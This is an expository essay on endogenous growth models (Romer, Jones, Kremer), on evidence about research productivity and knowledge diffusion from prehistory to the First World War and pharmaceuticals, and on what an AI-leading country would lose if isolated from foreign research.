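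But AI researchers build on earlier discoveries, as human researchers do, so a model in which knowledge does not help research at all is too extreme. If a foreign laboratory publishes a method that halves the computation an experiment needs, the leader can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. The leader would therefore lose something in either case.

The equipment version also depends on variety. Trade speeds up growth by giving researchers new kinds of machines, and each kind adds the same output regardless of which others are in use. Romer admits that this is a simplification, since trucks and trains can replace each other, while computers and communications networks are worth more together. The model therefore overstates the loss of a foreign machine that resembles one the leader already makes, and understates the loss of a machine without which the others are useless.

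### Many more researchers, no faster growth

Romer's equation implies that growth should have accelerated throughout the twentieth century, as more people went into research. Jones (1995) tested this prediction in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. The number of scientists and engineers in research and development in the United States rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, so by Romer's equation productivity should have been growing about five times as fast. Instead, productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and slowed in France and Japan.

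Growth was similarly steady over longer periods. Jones fitted a straight trend line to the logarithm of American income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The forecast was only about 5 percent too high. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) found average growth of 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 percent from 1950 to 1994.

Income fluctuates so much from year to year that these averages are imprecise. On Jones's 1995 figures, growth after 1950 could have been as much as 1.88 percentage points higher than before 1929, but that would only have doubled the growth rate.

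The equation fails even if discoveries cross borders and American growth depends on researchers everywhere, because the number of researchers rose steeply in all four countries. Some other force might have held growth down, but it would have had to strengthen just as fast as the number of researchers grew.

The same record casts doubt on the permanent gains in the table of the two countries. Many rich countries became much more open to trade after the Second World War, but their growth rates show no lasting increase. Greater openness may still have raised their incomes.

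### Jones's correction

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits the evidence. Inventors still look for profits and patents still protect them, but help from earlier discoveries no longer keeps pace with A. In the terms of the idea production function, β is above zero. The growth rate of technology, δ · E^λ / A^β, then stays constant only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which gives

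long-run growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

With λ = 1 and β = 3, research effort has to grow by 4.5 percent a year for technology to grow by 1.5 percent. The formula contains the growth rate of research effort but not its size, so a large economy and a small one have the same long-run growth if their research effort grows at the same rate.

Economists say a change has a growth effect if it permanently alters the growth rate, and a level effect if it alters growth only for a time but leaves the economy permanently above or below its former path. A larger research pool or a subsidy for research has a growth effect in Romer's model but a level effect in Jones's.

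If people do all the research, research effort cannot grow faster than the population forever, so long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth. For most of history, population in turn depended on technology, a feedback that Michael Kremer modelled. In *One Cold Link*, Karnofsky quotes a later estimate by Jones that population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in American incomes. The rest came from changes that cannot continue indefinitely, such as longer schooling and a rising share of researchers in the workforce.

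The limit is still a long way off. Jones puts the number of researchers in the world at fewer than 10 million, or one or two in every thousand people. He expects many more from China, India and other developing countries, and from groups that have had little chance to become inventors, such as women, who made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. He also considers the automation of research. A country whose supply of researchers has stopped growing could therefore keep its research pool growing with foreigners' discoveries or with AI systems.

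### How quickly ideas are getting harder to find

The loss from a smaller research pool depends on the size of β. Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity as growth divided by research effort. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of college graduates, so it counts equipment as well as people and gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. In their 2017 working paper, they found that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

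But total effort and average growth could be misleading measures. In the late 1990s, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others suggested that larger economies spread their researchers over more products. If the number of products grows in line with the population, each product has as many researchers as before and improves no faster, however easy ideas are to find. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, objects that this result requires the number of products to grow exactly in line with the population. If it grows more slowly, economic growth accelerates again, and if it grows faster, each product eventually stops improving.

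Bloom and colleagues tested this suggestion by looking at individual products and firms. Research productivity fell at more than 85 percent of the firms in their sample. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people; by 2006, the figure was just over one. But cancer research had become more productive in the decade before 1985, and cotton research improved on one of two measures.

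The working paper gives these values of β, on the assumption that λ is 1:

| Field | β |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | 3.4 |
| Corn | 4.5 or 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 3.8 or 6.3 |
| Wheat | 3.7 or 6.8 |
| Cotton | −0.9 or 2.5 |
| Density of computer chips | 0.2 |

The two values for each crop come from two measures of research. Research productivity falls faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips have the lowest β apart from the one negative value for cotton. Each improvement in chip density made the next only slightly harder, but density grew by about 35 percent a year, so the added difficulty accumulated quickly. Demand for computing was strong enough to fund the extra research.

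Research productivity may have fallen for reasons other than harder problems. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may do more research to defend their market position, and that governments may support too little basic science. If such causes explain part of the fall, the true β is lower than in the table. But β would have to be close to zero for Romer's growth effect to return.

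The dispute over products matters less for an AI leader, because in the models with many products a larger economy is also richer without growing faster in the long run. Statistical tests have not settled the dispute, and some favour those models.

### What a smaller research pool costs

In Jones's model, the long-run cost of a smaller pool follows from the growth formula. Call the long-run growth rate g. Setting it equal to δ · E^λ / A^β and solving for A gives

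A = (δ · E^λ / g)^(1/β)

The size of the pool does not affect g, so the long-run level of technology is proportional to E^(λ/β).

If a country suddenly loses access to three quarters of its research pool, its technology growth immediately falls to 0.25^λ of the old rate, and its long-run level of technology falls to 0.25^(λ/β) of what it would have been. With the illustrative values λ = 1 and β = 3, growth falls to a quarter of the old rate, and the long-run level falls to 63 percent of what it would have been.

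Growth recovers in between because the country falls behind its old path and has easier problems left to solve. The next table compares this with Romer's model, where β is 0. In both cases technology grew by 1.5 percent a year before the loss, and its level is shown as a percentage of what it would have been with the full pool.

| Years after the loss | Romer: growth | Romer: level | Jones: growth | Jones: level |
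|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38% | 100% | 0.38% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.38% | 89% | 0.51% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.38% | 80% | 0.68% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.38% | 57% | 1.14% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 32% | 1.45% | 64% |
| Long run | 0.38% | falls towards 0% | 1.50% | 63% |

At ordinary growth rates, a country would lose almost as much over the first twenty years in Jones's model as in Romer's. Income would eventually fall further than technology, because a less productive economy also builds fewer machines. If capital has an exponent of one third in the production formula, output per person would end up at half of what it would have been.

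The long-run loss can also be expressed as a delay. An economy with a quarter of the pool eventually lags the larger economy by the time it takes the pool to quadruple. If the pool grows at 4.5 percent a year, that is 31 years.

Levels of technology are hard to compare across fields, so the delay is often a better guide. With β = 0.2, the value for chips, a pool a quarter of the size would cut the long-run density of chips to about a thousandth of what it would have been. That is ten halvings, or a delay of 20 years if density doubles every two years. The delay for the whole economy is longer, even though its loss of technology looks far smaller.

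The delay shrinks if research effort grows faster. If a leader and its rivals all doubled their AI research effort every year, a leader with a quarter of the full pool would end up only two years behind an economy with all of it, though two years might still be too long in a close race.

The value of λ matters more for the immediate loss than for the long-run one. With λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, growth would fall at once to 35 percent of the old rate instead of 25 percent. The long-run level would fall to 65 percent, almost the same as with λ = 1. It depends only on the ratio λ/β, which can be estimated more precisely from the historical record than either parameter alone. Adjusting Bloom and colleagues' measurements to λ = 3/4 lowers β for the whole economy from 3.4 to about 2.6 but leaves the ratio close to 0.29.

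### When technology also supplies the researchers

These calculations assume that research effort grows at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. If AI systems do all the research, better technology increases research effort. Jones's reassuring result about long-run growth then no longer applies, because a country that falls behind in technology also has fewer researchers than it otherwise would.

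When research effort is proportional to technology and to the number of chips in the pool, and λ = 1, an economy with a quarter of the chips takes four times as long to reach any given level of technology. If r, the returns to research effort, is below 1, the smaller economy's technology stays at a fixed fraction of the larger one's in the long run, but if r is above 1, the gap in technology can become enormous.

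Ray Solomonoff's toy model, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, is an extreme case. In about three years and ten months, an economy with the full pool would multiply its technology by 32, while one with a quarter of the pool would improve its technology by only a third.

But if the pool is divided, a leader is unlikely to have the smaller part. Suppose it has three quarters of the world's research chips, other countries have the rest, and the two sides stop sharing discoveries. The leader's technology would grow 3.7-fold in those three years and ten months, and the others' 1.3-fold. The leader would reach the 32-fold level 16 months later than in an open world. Isolation would therefore leave it with much less technology, but it would still pull away from the others, and faster than if it had shared its discoveries with them.

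## More people, more ideas: Kremer's model and the isolated continents

Prehistory offers some direct evidence of what happens when a research pool splits. There is little from modern times, because no modern country has had to rely only on its own discoveries. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World, and for thousands of years the people in each place could build only on inventions made there. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) uses their history to test the theory that more people have more ideas and that better ideas support more people.

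### The theory in four steps

Kremer starts with a farming economy in which output (Y) depends on technology (A), people (P) and land (T). If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, the formula is

Y = A · P^(2/3) · T^(1/3)

The amount of land is fixed. If the population grows eightfold and technology stays the same, output only quadruples, so income per person halves.

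The second step comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Income therefore keeps returning to subsistence, and better technology makes people more numerous rather than richer. In this formula, doubling technology eventually supports eight times as many people.

Third, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Because inventions are nonrival, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast:

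growth rate of A = g · P

Here g is research productivity per person. This is Romer's equation with the whole population in place of skilled researchers.

The fourth step combines the other three. Population rises with the cube of technology, so it grows three times as fast:

growth rate of P = 3g · P

The population's percentage growth rate is thus proportional to its size, which makes the growth hyperbolic. A world of 200 million people grows at twice the percentage rate of a world of 100 million.

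The result can hold even if research gets harder. Kremer also used the more general research equation that Jones had proposed. In the notation of the idea production function, the population growth rate is then proportional to P^(λ − sβ), where s is land's share of output. Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive. If λ and β are both 1 and s is one third, the exponent is two thirds.

### A million years of population estimates

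Kremer compared the theory with estimates of world population from 1,000,000 BC to 1990, most of them from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). On average, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. The last column of the table applies that relationship to selected years.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (% a year) | Growth according to the fitted line (% a year) |
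|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The fit is loose in some centuries, partly because of disasters. The Mongol conquests reduced China's population from 115 million to 86 million in the thirteenth century, and the Black Death then killed a third of Europe's population. But when Kremer estimated the exponent on population from the data, he got 1.03, almost exactly the 1 that the simple model predicts.

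### Why the acceleration stopped

After about 1960 the population kept growing, but its growth rate began to fall. Kremer explains this in a way that fits the rest of his model. The number of children families can have limits how fast a population can grow, but technology improves faster and faster as the number of inventors rises. At some point technology grows faster than population, and incomes rise well above subsistence. Richer parents then have fewer children, because time spent on children means giving up higher wages and because education matters more.

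Women worldwide had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to figures in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman's less technical account for the funder Open Philanthropy. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the historical population trend and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

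The feedback loop broke because new technology still makes people richer but no longer makes the population grow. An AI leader that grows rich will not get more human researchers as a result, but it can invest in more AI systems, which are a kind of population.

### Was growth ever proportional to size?

Kremer's figures for the distant past are very uncertain. McEvedy and Jones's estimates before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries, as Guinnane (2021) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. McEvedy and Jones admitted that there was almost no evidence for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but gave figures anyway. For 35 percent of countries, they assumed the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

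The estimate for AD 1 matters most, because it determines whether growth sped up before modern times. McEvedy and Jones put it about 100 million below the total for AD 1000, partly because that better fitted the rising curve they expected. Their figure of 170 million implies that population grew by 0.037 percent a year over the previous ten thousand years and by 0.061 percent a year over the next 1,500. The demographer John Durand's ranges, which Kremer also lists, have midpoints of 300 million for AD 1 and 510 million for 1500. With those midpoints and the same estimate of 4 million for 10,000 BC, growth slowed from 0.043 to 0.035 percent a year. Kremer's regressions give similar results with Durand's data, but that series has only six dates, and the steep rise after 1750 dominates it.

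In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked at several other datasets, including archaeological ones, and found very little support for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel fitted the population data only up to 1700, the exponent was between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, so the early data cannot show that growth accelerated. Garfinkel thinks a single jump in growth, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, is at least as likely as hyperbolic growth.

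Roodman fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and got an exponent of 0.55. With that exponent, doubling the size of the world economy would raise its growth rate by 46 percent, compared with 100 percent in Kremer's model. For population, the exponent was also about half of Kremer's. But in such a model, any exponent above zero eventually leads to infinite output, and Roodman's median estimate of when this would happen is 2047. The model failed some of Roodman's tests. When it was fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was near the 95th percentile of its predictions. It also predicted much faster growth since 1960 than the world has had.

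Both studies therefore reject strict proportionality. Researchers still disagree about whether growth accelerated gradually or in a few jumps, and the existing figures cannot settle the question. In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a model of gradual acceleration needs fewer assumptions than one of separate revolutions, and that output clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel answered that farming and industrial economies differ in too many ways for one equation to describe both, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World a one-off boost after 1500.

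Automated research speeds up by itself only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Kremer estimated λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6 from the historical pattern and modern growth rates, so r = λ/β would be 2. Modern estimates for technology as a whole are about 0.3. Much of the gap arises because Kremer measured growth in research effort by population growth, which he put at 1 percent a year. The number of researchers has grown several times faster, so measuring effort by researchers gives a much lower return per unit of effort.

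Garfinkel found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if β, a key parameter, is estimated from recent data. Bloom and colleagues put β for the American economy at 3.1 in their published study, down from 3.4 in the working paper. With β = 3.1 and λ = 1, the exponent in the formula is −0.03 if land's share is a third, so growth no longer accelerates. If land's share is only a tenth, which Kremer also considers, the exponent is 0.69. The history of population is therefore weak evidence that automated research would accelerate.

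### Five regions divided by the sea

Kremer's regional test does not depend on the exact path of world population. If people had spread evenly over the land before the seas rose, the larger regions would have started with more inventors. They should then have progressed faster and ended up with better technology and more people per square kilometre.

In 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the regions' technology ranked in that order, with the Old World the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians, on an island slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. Flinders Island, near Tasmania, covers only about 680 square kilometres, and its inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

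| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | 0 | none given |

If land area had no connection with technology, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order. With Flinders Island included, the chance falls to 1 in 120.

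To predict population densities, Kremer assumed that every region had 0.031 people per square kilometre in 10,000 BC, and chose the research productivity that would bring the Old World to its actual density in 1500. The model then correctly predicts that density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly change, but the actual density of the Americas was more than six times the prediction. Kremer could raise the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2 by starting with a world population of 10 million instead of 4 million and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. The calculation also requires research productivity more than six times the level implied by world population growth.

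These predictions are very sensitive to the starting point. Under Kremer's formula, if the Old World had started with 1 percent more people, its population would have become infinite about forty years before 1500. The ranking is therefore better evidence than the predicted densities.

### Other explanations for the ranking

The ranking rests on five regions, one of them empty by 1500. The 1 in 24 figure also depends on the assumption that a large landmass has no other advantage. But a larger landmass probably has more kinds of wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, so its people might develop farming sooner even if population had no effect on invention. Land also differs in quality. More than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has a fairly favourable climate.

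Better population figures would probably not change the order, but they could increase the model's largest error. Guinnane reports that early twentieth-century estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico City before European contact ranged from 1.2 million to 18 million, and that later work narrowed the range to 1.2 million to 6.1 million. McEvedy and Jones's figures for the Americas are at the low end. Higher figures would put the Americas even further above the model's prediction. Roodman considers the data for the Americas too sparse for a separate statistical test.

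*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) provides some evidence from a larger sample of 40 small farming and herding groups. Differences in population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of kinds of food-getting tools the groups had, and for 39 percent of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. The risk of running out of food did not explain the pattern. But better tools also feed more people, so some of the correlation may exist because technology increases population, as in the second step of Kremer's model.

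### Skills that small groups may lose

In Kremer's simple model, a small population progresses slowly but never goes backwards. Tasmania may be an exception, since its people once made bone tools and later stopped. Henrich argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that Tasmanians lost a series of valuable skills over about 8,000 years because there were so few of them.

In Henrich's model, people try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then somebody does better, and the next generation copies that person instead. A larger group has more chances of such an improvement. The average skill changes in each generation by

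−a + b · (0.58 + ln N)

where a is how much skill the typical copy loses, b is how widely copies vary, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. If a is seven times b, a group of about 600 can maintain the skill. If a is nine times b, it takes about 4,500, which is close to the highest estimate of Tasmania's population. Small groups should therefore keep simple skills and lose difficult ones.

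The archaeological record may show the opposite. According to a review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), the Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. The paper also reports an experiment in which people built paper planes after studying earlier ones. Participants who saw one earlier plane improved on it from one generation to the next, while those who saw two or four did not. The participants who saw more planes had better ones to learn from, but may have had too much to remember.

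Theorists also disagree about the model. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that population matters much less under a different definition of complexity. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reviews the objections of other critics, who pointed to small populations with highly complex technology.

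Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that such counts can mislead, because the theory is about the number of people who share information. A band of 200 that regularly meets its neighbours may learn from thousands. They add that other laboratory experiments support the theory and that the case for it depends little on Tasmania alone. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody has a record of who learned from whom.

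An AI leader is unlikely to lose knowledge the way the Tasmanians did, because it can store designs and copy trained models without error. The risk is greater for skills that nobody has written down, such as those of experienced technicians in a foreign factory.

### Isolation in one direction or both

Kremer does not claim that countries with more people progress faster today, because the size of a country's own population no longer predicts its progress once ideas can cross borders, even slowly. Belgium is much richer than Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, although it has far fewer people. Belgians have the education and institutions to use technology that was mostly invented elsewhere. Kremer therefore had to go back to regions with no contact at all.

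The ancient regions neither sent nor received ideas, but a modern country can be isolated in only one direction. Suppose that an AI leader does 40 percent of the world's research, that the other countries share their discoveries with one another, and that nobody duplicates anyone else's work. The sizes of the two research pools then depend on which way ideas travel:

| Movement of ideas | Leader's pool | Other countries' pool |
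|---|---|---|
| Both ways | 100 | 100 |
| Neither way | 40 | 60 |
| Only to the leader | 100 | 60 |
| Only from the leader | 40 | 100 |

If the leader and the rest of the world don't share ideas, the larger side advances faster, as the Old World did. A leader with 40 percent of the research would fall behind the others, and one with 60 percent would pull ahead. The leader would do best by keeping its own discoveries secret while reading everyone else's. It would then have more ideas to draw on than the others, however little research it did itself. Kremer notes a milder version of this temptation, in which a country may prefer to "free ride" on foreign inventions rather than encourage its own citizens to have more children.

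The last row is the worst position for the leader. No government would choose it, but a leader could end up there if foreign laboratories shut it out while rivals copied its software. Even a leader that did 90 percent of the world's research would then have a smaller pool of ideas than its rivals.

A region also has to stay isolated to keep falling further behind. After the sea separated Britain from the continent around 5500 BC, Britain fell behind, but immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. In the long run, a country that receives ideas late grows as fast as the country that sends them. How far behind it stays depends on the delay and the pace of progress. In Kremer's model, technology improved by less than 0.02 percent a year for most of the last two thousand years, so a region that received every idea 500 years late would have been less than 10 percent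 behind. If technology improved by 30 percent a year, a delay of two years would leave the sender 69 percent ahead.

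## What large economies gain from the rest of the world today

Economists can estimate only indirectly what large modern economies gain from the rest of the world. They have used patents, a wartime break in scientific contact, the ageing of the American population, and comparisons between large and small countries. Small countries get most of their technology from abroad, but the estimates conflict for the largest economies, which most resemble a future AI leader.

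### Foreign research in American growth

Nobody records how ideas move between countries, but patent applications abroad provide indirect evidence. A foreign patent costs money, so inventors apply only where protection is likely to be worth the fee. Eaton and Kortum (1999), in *International technology diffusion*, used these applications to estimate how ideas moved among the five leading research economies. In their model, an invention reaches each foreign country after a random delay, and producers there adopt it if it is better than what they already use. They fitted the model to data on patents, productivity and research.

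*International Technology Diffusion* (Keller, 2004) surveys studies that estimate how much of each country's productivity growth came from its own research and how much came from abroad.

| Country | Own research | Foreign research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 60% | about 40% |
| Japan | about 35% | about 65% |
| Germany, France, United Kingdom | 11–16% | 84–89% |

The United States and Japan together drove at least two thirds of the growth in each of the five economies. An invention took about 11 years on average to reach another country, based on the diffusion rates Keller quotes. Eaton and Kortum assumed, rather than estimated, that inventions spread within their home country in about three weeks.

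The 40 percent gives a rough idea of what the United States would have lost in isolation. If it was the foreign share of the American research pool, Jones's model with λ = 1 and β = 3 implies that without foreign research, technology would at first have grown at 60 percent of its old rate. In the long run, its level would have been 16 percent lower than otherwise, a delay of about 11 years if the pool grew by 4.5 percent a year.

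David Coe and Elhanan Helpman found a much lower figure in 1995. They compared each country's productivity with its own research spending and that of its trading partners, giving more weight to the partners from which it imported most. In the seven largest rich economies, 1 percent more domestic research went with 0.23 percent higher productivity, and 1 percent more foreign research with only 0.06 percent, so about 21 percent of the combined effect came from abroad. In smaller rich countries, the foreign share was about 60 percent.

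Neither method is very reliable. Patents don't cover inventions that firms keep secret or skills that nobody can write down. Coe and Helpman weight foreign R&D by imports, so their estimate probably misses much of what engineers learn from papers and visits. Their estimate of the foreign effect also shrank by about 60 percent when they allowed for a general trend over time. For the United States, the foreign share was probably below half and may have been below a fifth.

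All these estimates also date from before China became a major research power. *Innovation-driven growth in a multi-country world* (Gross and Klein, 2023) describes China as still catching up with countries such as the United States, while its researchers also push the world frontier forward. American researchers therefore have more foreign work to learn from than they did in the 1990s, and the share of American growth that comes from foreign research may well have risen. China has probably depended on foreign research more than the United States, as countries that are catching up usually do.

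Countries also benefit less from foreign research the farther they are from it. In Keller's own study of nine mostly smaller rich countries, the effect of research in the five leading economies fell by half with every additional 1,200 kilometres. Distance mattered less by the early 1990s than in the late 1970s, but it still mattered. One likely reason is that much technical knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot fully write it down and have to demonstrate it in person. David Teece studied companies that were transferring technology abroad, often to their own subsidiaries, and found that the transfer accounted for almost 20 percent of a project's total cost. Those companies wanted the transfer to succeed, so a leader trying to learn from unwilling foreigners would spend more or learn less.

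### Scientists on opposite sides of a war

The First World War divided the world's researchers in a way that came close to an experiment. Before 1914, scientists published in one another's journals and met at international conferences. The war separated the Allies, such as Britain and France, from the Central Powers, led by Germany. Journals from the other side arrived late, and organizers cancelled conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from the defeated countries. They lost contact with German scientists, who had won more than 40 percent of the prewar Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry.

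*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) traces how the First World War cut scientists off from enemy research, using two worldwide lists of university scientists and the contents of 160 leading journals. The share of citations that went to recent work from the other side fell by about 85 percent, relative to work from the author's own country. Most scientists probably did not know about the new enemy papers, rather than refusing to cite them, because they cited enemy papers from before the war as often as ever. Scientists in neutral countries did not cite foreign work any less.

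To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on the best foreign research with fields that had relied on the best research at home. American biochemists had depended heavily on work from the other side, while American biologists had not. After 1914, the number of papers biochemists published fell by about 30 percent relative to biologists. Scientists in fields that had relied on foreign research also did less work that led to a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms of the kind that later appeared in patents, such as "magnetron," which appeared 9,638 times.

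War disrupts science in many other ways, and Iaria and colleagues checked for several of them. The result held when they compared scientists in the same field and on the same side, which removes the effect of any disruption shared by, for example, all Allied chemists. It also held when they excluded chemists, many of whom were developing weapons. They found no sign in more than 6,500 obituaries that scientists in the exposed fields had died in greater numbers.

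The 30 percent is a difference between two groups, however, so it understates the harm to American science as a whole if the biologists also lost something, and overstates it if they gained students or money at the biochemists' expense. Papers are also an imperfect measure of knowledge. The two sides' research topics drifted apart, and some of that drift may have reduced duplication.

The loss depended on a very small part of foreign science. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 percent of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. Where the best work in each field is done could therefore matter more to an AI leader than the leader's overall share of the world's researchers. A leader with the best AI laboratories might depend little on foreign research in AI, as the biologists did, but heavily on it in materials science or precision optics,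 as the biochemists did.

### Whether more customers bring more inventions

A foreign market can also speed up discovery by making research more profitable. This effect is hard to measure because good products also create large markets, so sales may lead to inventions or inventions to sales. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided the problem by using changes in the age of the American population, which do not depend on what drug companies invent. As the baby boomers aged, the market shrank for drugs taken mostly by young people and grew for those taken by middle-aged people.

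For each type of drug, they calculated how the market would have changed if people of every age had kept the same habits. When this potential market grew by 1 percent, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4 percent. Other data suggested that actual sales also rose by about 4 percent for each 1 percent of potential growth, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual sales.

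A later study, *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015), used newer data and methods and found a much weaker effect. It estimated that a market 1 percent larger brings 0.23 percent more new drugs. At that rate, each additional drug requires about $2.5 billion of additional revenue. That sum is plausible because making and distributing drugs takes about half of the revenue, which leaves $1.25 billion to cover a development cost of $800 million to $1 billion. Dubois and colleagues add that one would expect a weak response if companies have already found the easier drugs.

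The two estimates give very different answers for a country that loses its foreign buyers. Around 2000, the United States made up about 40 percent of the world drug market. If companies had been able to sell only there, a proportional response would have cut the number of new drugs by 60 percent. With Dubois and colleagues' figure, the fall would have been 19 percent. Both calculations assume a far larger change in market size than anyone has observed, but the smaller figure is better supported because it agrees with independent estimates of what it costs to develop a drug. Acemoglu and Linn had to combine two separate estimates to get the larger figure, and they acknowledge that the extra drugs a larger market attracts may be less valuable.

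The comparison between types of drug doesn't rule out that companies may have moved researchers from young people's illnesses to those of the middle-aged without hiring more researchers. In that case, market size affected which drugs companies looked for more than how many they found in total.

Larger markets may also do little for basic science. In 2006, the American government began paying for older people's prescriptions through Medicare Part D, which enlarged the market for their drugs. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) found no effect of this larger market on biomedical research over the next decade. An AI leader that lost foreign customers might therefore lose products sooner than the science behind them.

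Governments can replace some private demand. Acemoglu and Linn describe work by Amy Finkelstein on policies that made vaccines more profitable, including a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all American infants against hepatitis B. Companies responded by running more clinical trials of new vaccines. The extra buyers were all domestic, and a leader could create more the same way if it were willing to pay.

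### Home markets and early industry

Ades and Glaeser (1999), in *Evidence on Growth, Increasing Returns, and the Extent of the Market*, tested how market size affects the growth of whole economies. They started from two theories with opposite predictions about trade. If poor countries grow slowly because their people cannot buy enough to keep a modern factory busy, then foreign buyers should help them, and income at home should matter less. But if growth comes from practice in making advanced goods, trade could hold poor countries back, because they would specialize in simple goods from which they learn little.

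One study covers growth from 1960 to 1985 in 64 countries where income was $1,650 a person or less in 1960. In fairly closed countries, where exports and imports together came to 22 percent of output, each additional $100 of income in 1960 was associated with about 0.17 percentage points more growth a year. Where trade came to 49 percent of output, starting income was unrelated to growth. Foreign customers seemed to make up for poor customers at home, as Smith and Young would have expected.

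Their simplest equation also implies that the benefit of trade shrank as countries got richer. More trade went with clearly faster growth at an income of about $400, but not at about $1,130.

American states in the nineteenth century followed the same pattern. Ades and Glaeser measured development by the share of people living in towns, and access to markets by the distance to major ports and by railways outside the state. Early development predicted later growth much more strongly in isolated states. People in states with larger markets had more specialized occupations, and states with more specialization grew faster, though specialization accounted for only part of the advantage of larger markets.

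Fast-growing countries may trade more because they grow, rather than the other way round. Ades and Glaeser therefore also predicted each country's trade from its geography, such as its area and whether it had a coast, and the pattern became stronger. But the growth record is noisy, and other economists who tested many possible causes of growth between 1960 and 1990 found that neither trade nor the size of the home market predicted it reliably. Ades and Glaeser also measured home demand by income per person, whereas Young defined the size of a market as its total production.

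These conclusions cover only early industrialization, when firms first pay the fixed costs of mass production. Among countries with incomes above $1,650, the richer ones no longer grew faster. The result would matter for a rich country today only if automation brought back those early conditions, with many industries having to pay for new kinds of factories at the same time.

### Why small countries are not poor

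Gross and Klein point out that a country's size has no clear connection with its income per person or how fast that income grows. Canada has about an eighth of the population of the United States, yet its income per person has been only about 20 percent lower for decades. Simple models of ideas and trade, by contrast, imply that large countries should be much richer than small ones.

Openness partly explains why small countries can be prosperous, as in Kremer's example of Belgium. Gross and Klein cite work by Alberto Alesina and colleagues, who found that small size is a handicap only for countries that are not very open. The prosperity of small countries therefore doesn't show that a country could do without the rest of the world.

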